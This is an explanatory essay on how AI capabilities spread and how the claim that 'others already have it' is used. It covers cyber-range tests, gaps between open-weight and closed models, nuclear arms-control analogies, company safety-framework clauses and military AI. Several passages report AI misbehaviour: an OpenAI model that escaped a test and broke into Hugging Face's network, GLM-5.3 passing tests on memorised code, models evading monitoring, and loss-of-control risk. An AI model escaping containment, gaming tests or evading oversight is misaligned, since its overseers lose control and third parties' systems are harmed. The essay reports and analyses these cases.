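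A state can also use a model for espionage without being able to train one. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported a large spying campaign in which AI did almost all the work, and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that had misused Claude. The group needed only access to Claude. The number of intelligence services using such models could therefore rise quickly even if no one else learned to train them.

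### What the cyber tests found

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

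AISI then spent five months building a harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run.

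| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though it didn't give them login credentials. The network was also small, with no real users or cloud services, and AISI had turned off one of the standard Windows protections for technical reasons, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains.

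But AISI thinks the models can probably do more than it observed. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks on their own.

These results describe the capability OpenAI itself holds, while its customers get the same models with the safeguards on. AISI has not yet run the test on other companies' latest models. In early December 2026, a developer arguing that others could break into a network like Zero Energy could cite a published result for only one company.

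### How far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. An open-weight model that is six months behind scores about as well as the best closed models did six months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* applied this method to GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 on short tasks and one from November 2025 on simulated networks. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

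In October, the research group Epoch AI published a newer measurement, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models. In May, Epoch AI had found that the average gap in general capability since January was only four months. Haigh uses a figure of four to six months and expects open-weight models with cyber skills comparable to Astra's during 2027.

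A gap of a few months can still mean a large difference in ability when the leading models improve suddenly. In July, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, South China Morning Post, 2026).

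GLM-5.3 was much closer to Mythos Preview, the model that had caused alarm in April. It succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to build exploits for part of Google's Chrome browser, and Mythos Preview succeeded in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu. But CAISI, the US government's testing centre, also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

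The security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion, although GLM-5.3 completed only three of its thirteen attack scenarios. In a separate exercise, the model had to find flaws that testers had added to public code. Its memory of the original code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, which is a reason to be careful with test scores (Help Net Security, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, 2026). Memory can't explain everything, since Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to find previously unknown flaws. Closed models also rely on memorised code, so memorisation affects estimates of what open and closed models can do more than estimates of the gap between them.

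### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

People who write about AI agreements have borrowed ideas from nuclear arms control, and the comparison works better for training a model than for possessing one.

A nuclear bomb requires fissile material and a leading AI model requires enormous computing power, both of which are scarce. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives 12 months as the shortest planned construction time for a one-gigawatt data centre, which draws about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. The fastest that a leading data centre has been built so far is around four months. Few organisations can afford such a project, and it is hard to hide.

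A developer trains a model once and can then copy it as often as it likes, whereas a state that wants ten bombs needs about ten times as much uranium as it would for one. Running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original, and the hardware needed for a given level of capability falls over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year or less.

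AI also has an equivalent of breakout time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement in which two countries pause AI development and the one that is behind might secretly continue. The "catch-up time" is how long that country would need to reach the level at which the leader stopped. In the calibrated model it starts at 12 months, coincidentally the same as Carlson's estimate of Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal. It falls to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and to 5.74 months after two, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and a cheating country could close the same gap faster.

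The leader is safe if it can detect the cheating and restart before the other country catches up, or if the pause will end before then. Suppose the pause lasts three years and the leader needs seven months to detect the cheating and restart. The leader is safe at the start and after one year. After two years it is not, because the other country needs only 5.74 months to catch up and the pause has twelve months left. A two-year pause might just work, because by the time the other country could catch up in under seven months, the pause would have less than seven months left.

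For longer agreements, *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests response standards that change over time, an earlier restart or additional safeguards. The 2015 deal limited Iran's centrifuges and uranium stock, which kept its breakout time from shrinking. A limit on new data centres might do the same for AI.

States could also prepare to leave an AI agreement while still obeying it. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, developers who expected an agreement to expire could spend its last months getting ready to expand, which closely resembles nuclear hedging. Many treaties also let a state withdraw after giving notice. The NPT requires ninety days, which is less time than even the fastest data centre took to build. A state could therefore give notice, leave and start training before a rival that began building when notice was given had finished.

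The comparison is weaker once someone has trained the model. A state with a fuel plant still has to enrich the uranium further and build a warhead, which gives others time to respond. An AI developer has no comparable step, because Fable and Mythos are already the same model and the company decides which safeguards to apply. The closest equivalents are the organisational tasks of getting into a target and avoiding its defenders.

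Building a first nuclear bomb is also a definite event, whereas AI development has no agreed endpoint. *Agreements Have a Clock* measures catch-up time against a rival's level, which may be commonplace a year later. A state that built a crude bomb today would still alarm its neighbours, but a hacking model that was exceptional in April 2026 had an open-weight equal by September.

Inspectors could probably find large data centres and might check records of what their operators had trained. *Agreements Have a Clock* proposes declared facilities, auditable training records and agreed inspection procedures, but leaves open how well they would work. These measures would not reveal a copy of a model's weights, which fits on ordinary storage drives. Nobody can establish how many copies of GLM-5.3 exist, whereas the IAEA can account for uranium by weighing it.

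Copying is also irreversible. South Africa dismantled its nuclear bombs, but AISI notes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer cannot delete copies that other people have downloaded.

The civilian benefits are broader than those of enrichment, and they come more directly from the dangerous skill itself. Defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly sessions in which British government staff used advanced models to look for flaws in public code from across government. Open weights also let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change.

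Open-weight AI models can be useful in an emergency. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the network of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital needs longer.

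Another Epoch AI study supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before most users receive them, and GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders benefit from finding flaws only if they can distribute the fixes faster than attackers can study them.

The last difference is that no treaty comparable to the NPT covers AI models. A developer can therefore argue from the *Lotus* principle that international law allows whatever it does not prohibit, whether or not anyone else has the capability. But the developer can't cite Japan's record as reassurance, because Japan's plants are under an inspection system that AI doesn't have. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risk of certain closed models, but it reportedly does not cover open-weight ones.

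### The first developer's part in the spread

AI capabilities spread quickly, so "others already have it" becomes true much sooner for AI than for uranium enrichment. In early April 2026, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so disruptive that it allowed only a handful of organisations to use it. Less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards. GLM-5.3 followed in August. By contrast, even a demonstration centrifuge plant took ten years on average.

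The first developer may have helped make the claim true. It shows competitors that the capability is possible, which makes them more willing to spend money on it. Others can also distill models from the outputs of its public service. Nobody has measured how much either effect contributed to GLM-5.3, and Zhipu might have reached the same level without them.

AISI saw a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, so if Anthropic had abstained, it could at most have delayed the skill's spread. Suppose, with invented dates, that one company reaches a capability in January, a second would have reached it independently in April, and an open-weight model follows six months after whichever comes first. The open-weight model then appears in July, but would have appeared in October if the first company had abstained. The first company is responsible for three months of wider access, along with any benefit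 or harm in those months.

In August, a third company in this example could truthfully say that others already had the capability. The first company could say so too, but it had helped create that situation. The same claim would have been false in December, before anyone had the capability.

A company that stays in the lead is always in that December position with its next model. When others match its older model, that does not show that anyone has matched the new one. By the time GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview, Anthropic had already released more capable successors. In November it reported that Mythos 5.2 could rediscover 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, up from 78.3% for Mythos 5.1.

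Anthropic defended its limited release differently, arguing, according to Fasano and colleagues, that it gave defenders a head start before malicious actors had similar models. That can be a good reason to develop a capability first, particularly if the defenders use the time well. But it depends on others not having the capability yet, so a developer can't make this argument for a model while also arguing that others already have the capability.

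## AI companies that may lower safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones

Several AI companies have written a version of the argument from adoption into their safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. Most of these frameworks call for stronger mitigations (measures to prevent misuse, theft or loss of control of a model) once a model reaches a certain level of capability. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counted thirteen organisations that had published a framework by October 2025. At least six of them took competitors' models into account: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. In the clearest of these frameworks, a company may lower its mitigations if a competitor has an equally capable model with weaker ones.

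### How the baseline changes the answer

These policies rely on marginal risk, which is the risk an actor adds compared with a stated baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. Marginal risk is usually easier to estimate because AI catastrophes are rare, which leaves little data for calculating a total probability.

A company can get very different estimates of the risk its model adds by choosing different baselines. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% without AI and 1.5% with the models of 2023. Two companies then develop equally capable new models. Either model alone would raise the chance to 3%, and both together would raise it to 3.2%.

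| Baseline | Chance of an attack before the company's release | Chance afterwards | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 3% | 2 percentage points |
| The models of 2023 | 1.5% | 3% | 1.5 points |
| A competitor's new model | 3% | 3.2% | 0.2 points |

The two releases together raise the chance by 1.7 points from its 2023 level, but each company can say that its own model adds only 0.2 points to the risk from the other's. The remaining 1.3 points appear in neither company's figure. Each of Parfit's two gunmen could likewise truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway.

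Other industries also use relative baselines, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulators hold that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. They acknowledge that biosecurity researchers sometimes reason as AI companies do, since one more laboratory working with a virus may add little risk if many already have it. But those laboratories operate under strict outside oversight.

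### What the six policies allowed in 2025

The six companies' clauses differed a good deal. These are the versions that Williams and colleagues compared in October 2025:

| Company and date of text | How competitors' models mattered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | It might lower its mitigations if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It could adjust its mitigations if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones |
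| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | It might adjust its security if its model was not meaningfully different from public models with weaker security |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model" |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon, February 2025 | A model reached the weapons or cyber threshold only if it gave more help than public research and existing tools |

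OpenAI attached the most conditions. It had to confirm rigorously that the other developer had such a model without comparable mitigations, and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also had to announce the adjustment, keep its mitigations more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they were more protective.

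The requirement to stay more protective prevents two companies from undercutting each other in turn. On a 0-to-10 scale of mitigations, a company at 8 whose rival is at 4 could drop to 5 but no further, and the same rule would give the rival no reason to go below 4. But the least careful developer still determines how far the others may drop. If a newcomer releases an equally capable model with mitigations at 1, both companies could drop to 2.

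Anthropic broadened its clause over time. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if another developer was passing a threshold without equivalent mitigations and so posed a serious risk to the world. In return, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government for regulation.

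Taken literally, Meta's definition would put neither of two models at the critical level if each could enable the same attack, because the attack would not depend on either one in particular. Williams and colleagues find it unclear how Meta applied the definition in practice. The definition also makes the comparison with other models harder for outsiders to see. OpenAI would have to announce that it was lowering a mitigation, while a company that had decided its model was not critical would have no lowered mitigation to announce.

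### The companies' case

A safeguard can hinder legitimate users without protecting anyone. Suppose a company's model refuses questions about dangerous chemistry. This stops some criminals but also turns away some honest chemists. If a competitor releases an equally capable model that answers such questions, the criminals can use that one instead. The first model's refusals still hinder honest chemists, but they may no longer make the public safer.

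This argument resembles "if I don't, someone else will", but it can be stronger because the other company may already have released its model. Glover's scientist had to predict that someone else would take the weapons job, whereas a company can point to a model already on the market. Anthropic's clause lost some of this advantage because it also covered developers who were only about to pass a threshold, which still requires a prediction.

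In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic has since argued more broadly that if one developer paused to improve safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. If that is right, abstaining makes things worse, which is Green's fifth condition.

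The argument for lowering safeguards when a competitor has weaker ones is serious, though it comes from companies that profit from going ahead. Mitigations take time and money, and Williams and colleagues think companies may worry that this puts them at a competitive disadvantage, even though none of the six frameworks mentioned it. But strong mitigations can also help a company commercially, for example by winning customers' trust or preparing it for future regulation.

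### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

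The clause from 2025 is also gone. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It makes stronger promises about "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. It will delay such a model if necessary in either of two situations:

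- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

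The list omits the case where a careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, although it would "strongly consider" pausing, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company is no longer committed to withholding potentially unsafe models "if someone else did it first". That is a fair description of the omitted case, which the old clause was written to cover.

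In other respects, the new policy makes the argument easier to check. If Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must explain how its models and mitigations compare with its competitors' and how much the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must both approve the decision.

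Anthropic also uses an older baseline for one important threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a weapons team would otherwise have to recruit, and one example of "otherwise" is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's latest release therefore can't make Anthropic's model look harmless on that measure, and can affect only how Anthropic responds to the danger.

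Anthropic wrote in the July version that it fears a situation in which a cautious developer's pause leaves the world less safe. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The rewrite therefore changed a commitment in anticipation of what competitors might do.

### What a company would have to know

A company that wants to lower its mitigations on these grounds has to establish that the competitor's model has the dangerous capability, that the competitor's mitigations are weaker, and that total risk would stay about the same. Being fairly confident of each isn't enough, because if a company is 80% sure of each and the three judgements are independent, the chance that all three are correct is only about 51%.

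Companies find it hard to determine how capable even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections without having determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A company has less evidence about a competitor's model. Published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated, and companies test in different ways. If a company overestimates a competitor's model, it may lower its own mitigations in response to a danger that model doesn't pose.

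Mitigations are also hard to compare, because competitors keep some of theirs secret and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer does to prevent misuse. Two developers may also get equally good protection by different methods. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own mitigations work.

Both judgements are easier to make for open-weight models, because anyone can download and test them, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. For closed models, companies would have to cooperate, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they evaluated each other's models.

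A company with a financial interest in the result may also overrate its own mitigations, underrate its competitors', and too quickly accept a conclusion that saves it money. Most of the policies leave room for such errors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most providers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and that it is unclear who has the final say.

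### When one more unguarded model adds risk

Even if a company is right that its competitor has weaker safeguards, it has to show that lowering its own would not raise total risk. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold.

Criminals would have to know about the competitor's unguarded model. Many may not, because its dangerous abilities may not be public knowledge, and a criminal may try a famous model before an obscure one. They would also have to be able to switch to it easily. They probably can in most cases, but an open-weight model may need expensive hardware and some skill to set up, whereas a popular chatbot needs only an account.

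Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. Seventy of them know about the unguarded model and can run it, and the other 30 will try only the well-known company's product. If that company lowers its mitigations, the number who can get help rises from 70 to 100, even though an equally capable unguarded model was already available. These numbers are invented, but the effect would be largest for the companies with the most users, so their position resembles that of an influential state considering enrichment.

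The last condition is that two unguarded models are no more useful to criminals than one. Williams and colleagues think this is unlikely, since models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw in a program and another at writing the code to exploit it.

The argument is weaker for accidents. A chatbot can give harmful medical advice or reinforce a user's delusions without anyone intending it, and the number of people affected depends on how many use the chatbot. If a careless company's chatbot has 10 million users and seriously harms one in 100,000, it harms 100 people. If a competitor with 500 million users lowers its safeguards to the same level, its chatbot harms another 5,000 people, and the existence of the first chatbot does not reduce that number.

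The argument that a competitor's weaker safeguards justify lowering one's own is weakest for loss of control, in which a model escapes human oversight and acts on its own. A criminal who already has a competitor's model may not need another, but loss of control doesn't depend on anyone choosing between models. Suppose two models each have an independent 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event. The chance that neither does is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the chance of at least one event is 1.99%, almost double the risk from one model.

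Treating the two risks as independent is a simplification. If both models had the same hidden fault and it showed up under the same conditions, the combined chance could be closer to 1%. It could also exceed 1.99%, because escaped models might reinforce each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code.

### How small increases add up

A company might concede that lowering its safeguards adds some risk but consider the increase too small to matter. Williams and colleagues worry about the combined effect of many companies reasoning this way. If ten decisions in a row each raise total risk by 2%, the risk ends up about 22% higher, so an initial risk of 5% would become about 6.1%.

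The total increase in risk can go unnoticed because each company measures the risk it adds against the level left by the previous one. If each company adds 2%, the tenth starts from a level that is already almost 20% higher and correctly reports adding only 2%. If every company used the same fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, the tenth would have to report the whole increase. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that marginal risk could lead to "risk creep".

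Standards could also fall suddenly. If several companies had clauses like these, one developer that abandoned its mitigations could give all the others grounds to reduce theirs at once. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* similarly warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could lead companies to weaken standards collectively.

These are predictions about how companies would use the clauses, not observations of a decline that has already happened.

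### Common practice and the law

A company that lowered its safeguards might have to defend the decision in court. Someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. The company could argue that the harm would have happened anyway, or that its precautions were normal for the industry.

Williams and colleagues use an asbestos example to show why the claim that the harm would have happened anyway is weak. In their example, a worker spends a career in five asbestos mines, none of which protects its workers, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because exposure at the other four was enough. If courts accepted this argument from every company, none would be liable, although together they caused the illness. Some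 jurisdictions therefore hold each company liable for failing to protect the worker, even though no single company could have prevented the illness.

An AI company would be in a similar position to a mining company if several models had contributed to the same harm, for example by helping someone make intimate images of a person without their consent. But a victim might find it harder to win a lawsuit against the AI company, because it could blame the criminal who misused its model, whereas a mining company exposes its own workers to the hazard.

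Taking the same precautions as everyone else has been a weak defense in American law since the 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs, one of them the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges off New Jersey in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that had led other tugs to take shelter. Most tug owners at the time did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner responsible. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

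Common practice is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but a court can find that the whole industry was careless. An AI company that removed a mitigation might be in a worse position than the tug owner, who had never supplied radios. By adopting the mitigation earlier, the company would have shown that it recognised the danger and that the precaution was practical.

Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code separates safety mitigations from security mitigations, which protect a model against theft and unauthorised access. Williams and colleagues read the Code as letting a company compare its model with open-weight models when it decides how much security it needs. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is no better than one anybody can download.

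They are less sure whether a company may make such comparisons for safety mitigations, which include measures against misuse. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the Code, so the Code is probably ambiguous on this point. The reasoning about theft doesn't apply to a public chatbot, because weakening the chatbot's mitigations also affects people who would never have downloaded a model.

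### Agreed limits instead

Companies that fear being undercut could agree on limits that apply to all of them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. Developers would commit not to cross a first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first have to find a replacement for the current method of monitoring a model, which is to read the reasoning it writes out.

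Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss, and lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers usually report its logarithm, known as the loss. On OpenAI's main test data, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be.

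OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, discussed competitive pressure on AI safeguards on 30 November, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers could relax as safety techniques improved. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They argue that standards must be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether other companies were following comparable standards.

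On this account, OpenAI is in something like an assurance game, in which it would prefer restraint if it could trust others to show it too. The September pause also shows that a leading company can hold back for a time without any agreement. Anthropic similarly delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. These short pauses don't prove that a company could sustain a long one, but they weaken the claim that companies can't act alone.

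Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the developer rewards the model for solving problems, which can make it much more capable without changing the loss. Pachocki had acknowledged a similar weakness, and also that figures are hard to compare between companies that use different test data.

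Kaplan's comparison of older OpenAI models shows how large the effect can be. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports these figures, in which the score is Anthropic's internal measure of general capability:

| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

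凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) describes the other two drawbacks, which concern how companies would respond to a limit. A developer could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Developers might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

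Kaplan would therefore also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research. He suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies and having each company wait before using a new model internally to build the next one. If the same auditors had access to several companies, they could make the competitor clauses easier to apply by comparing capabilities and mitigations without revealing trade secrets.

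International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki did not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce their proposal. An agreement among American companies would also leave out Zhipu and other Chinese developers, so its members could still point to a competitor with weaker mitigations. On the day Altman and Brockman published their proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation to require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight of advanced AI. A law could bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement, but only those within its jurisdiction.

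## Governments that cite rivals' military AI

Governments argue that they need military AI because a rival has it or soon will, much as companies point to competitors with weaker safeguards. Few governments argue that it is harmless. This is the argument from adoption applied to security. It is stronger for some uses of AI than for others, because a country sometimes needs a defence against a rival's weapon more than it needs the same weapon.

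### What the United States, China and Ukraine argue

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War (formerly Secretary of Defense), signed the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. In it he calls military AI a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means getting an AI system to do what people intend, so Hegseth is accepting a higher chance that a system will misbehave to get it sooner. He wants the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. One of his seven priority projects, Swarm Forge, is meant to find new ways to use AI in combat and to counter it.

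When he presented the strategy, Hegseth said that the United States must dominate military AI "so no adversary can exploit this technology" (New Kerala's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure Military Dominance*). President Trump made the same argument in a CBS interview in November, saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" (Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*). He added that he didn't mind guardrails, as long as regulation did not leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*).

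Both men claim necessity, and neither suggests that Chinese adoption makes American military AI lawful. Hegseth treats legality as a separate matter, and ordered that contracts for AI services allow the military "any lawful use".

But a country that only needed to match its rival would be content with parity, whereas Hegseth wants to extend a lead, and Trump says the United States is already ahead. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump refused to work with him on AI rules because doing so would make it harder for American companies to build better products than their Chinese rivals (Babel's *Трамп заявив, що не хоче співпрацювати з Китаєм у регулюванні ШІ*). That sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game, because Trump seems to want the lead whatever China does.

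Trump also said that China has no guardrails, which is an overstatement. China has regulated public chatbots since 2023, although those rules don't cover its armed forces.

China's government promises not to engage in an AI arms race with anyone in the State Council Information Office's white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). The same sentence says that China is developing military AI "in accordance with global military revolution trends" and its own security needs. This is close to a literal argument from adoption, that China's army must change because the world's armies are changing. The government gives a similar account of its nuclear weapons, which it says it was "compelled" to develop to resist nuclear threats and break a monopoly.

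China also objects to technological barriers as unfair, holding that all countries have a right to develop technology for peaceful purposes. That is a reasonable complaint about barriers to, say, chips for hospitals, but it does not establish a right to weapons. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesman, criticised countries that use a lead in AI to seek "absolute military dominance", and said that weapons must stay under human control (TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*). In September the defence minister, Dong Jun, called for international rules on AI, while China's military gives the technology high priority, according to The Straits Times' *China defence minister urges nations to step up AI oversight*.

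Ukraine, a middle power at war, has a more specific need. Russian jammers cut the link between Ukrainian drones and their operators, so Ukraine wants drones that can carry on by themselves, the defence analyst Heiko Borchert told Science|Business. This need doesn't depend on Russia having the same capability. Ukraine would need such drones even if Russia had no autonomous weapons, and would need them much less if Russia kept autonomous weapons but stopped jamming. Ukraine's claim of necessity is stronger than the American or Chinese one because Ukraine is fighting off an invasion and can name the problem that autonomy solves.

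### Counting the states that have military AI

The *Global Military AI Tracker* (2026) found documented military AI activity in 73 countries, not counting the United States and China, and an official strategy or policy in 54 of them. It draws on press releases, government announcements, journalism and think-tank research. Its definition is broad. A country qualifies if its defence ministry has a contract for a general-purpose model, if a foreign company sells it AI for surveillance, or if it has its own drone programme. Because the tracker adds any country where it finds such activity, every country on the list can be expected to have some.

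A government can cite fewer states as precedents for developing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. In an older review, Human Rights Watch named six states investing heavily in these weapons: China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Australia, Turkey and others were also investing in them.

SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) is more useful because it treats each type of system separately. Its categories include air defences, robotic sentry guns and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle an area until they find a target. The type matters because a ship's gun that automatically shoots down missiles is a poor precedent for a drone that finds and attacks people.

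Observers disagree about how widely armies use autonomous weapons. SIPRI (2026) lists them among the technologies "routinely used" in armed conflicts. Activists say armies have deployed independently striking drones only in select instances, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

Much of this disagreement is probably about definitions. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions at targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The Hornet can detect, track and engage a target by itself. But if a person chose the target and the software only steered the drone over the last few kilometres, many people would not call the weapon autonomous, and the published figures don't show how many strikes worked that way.

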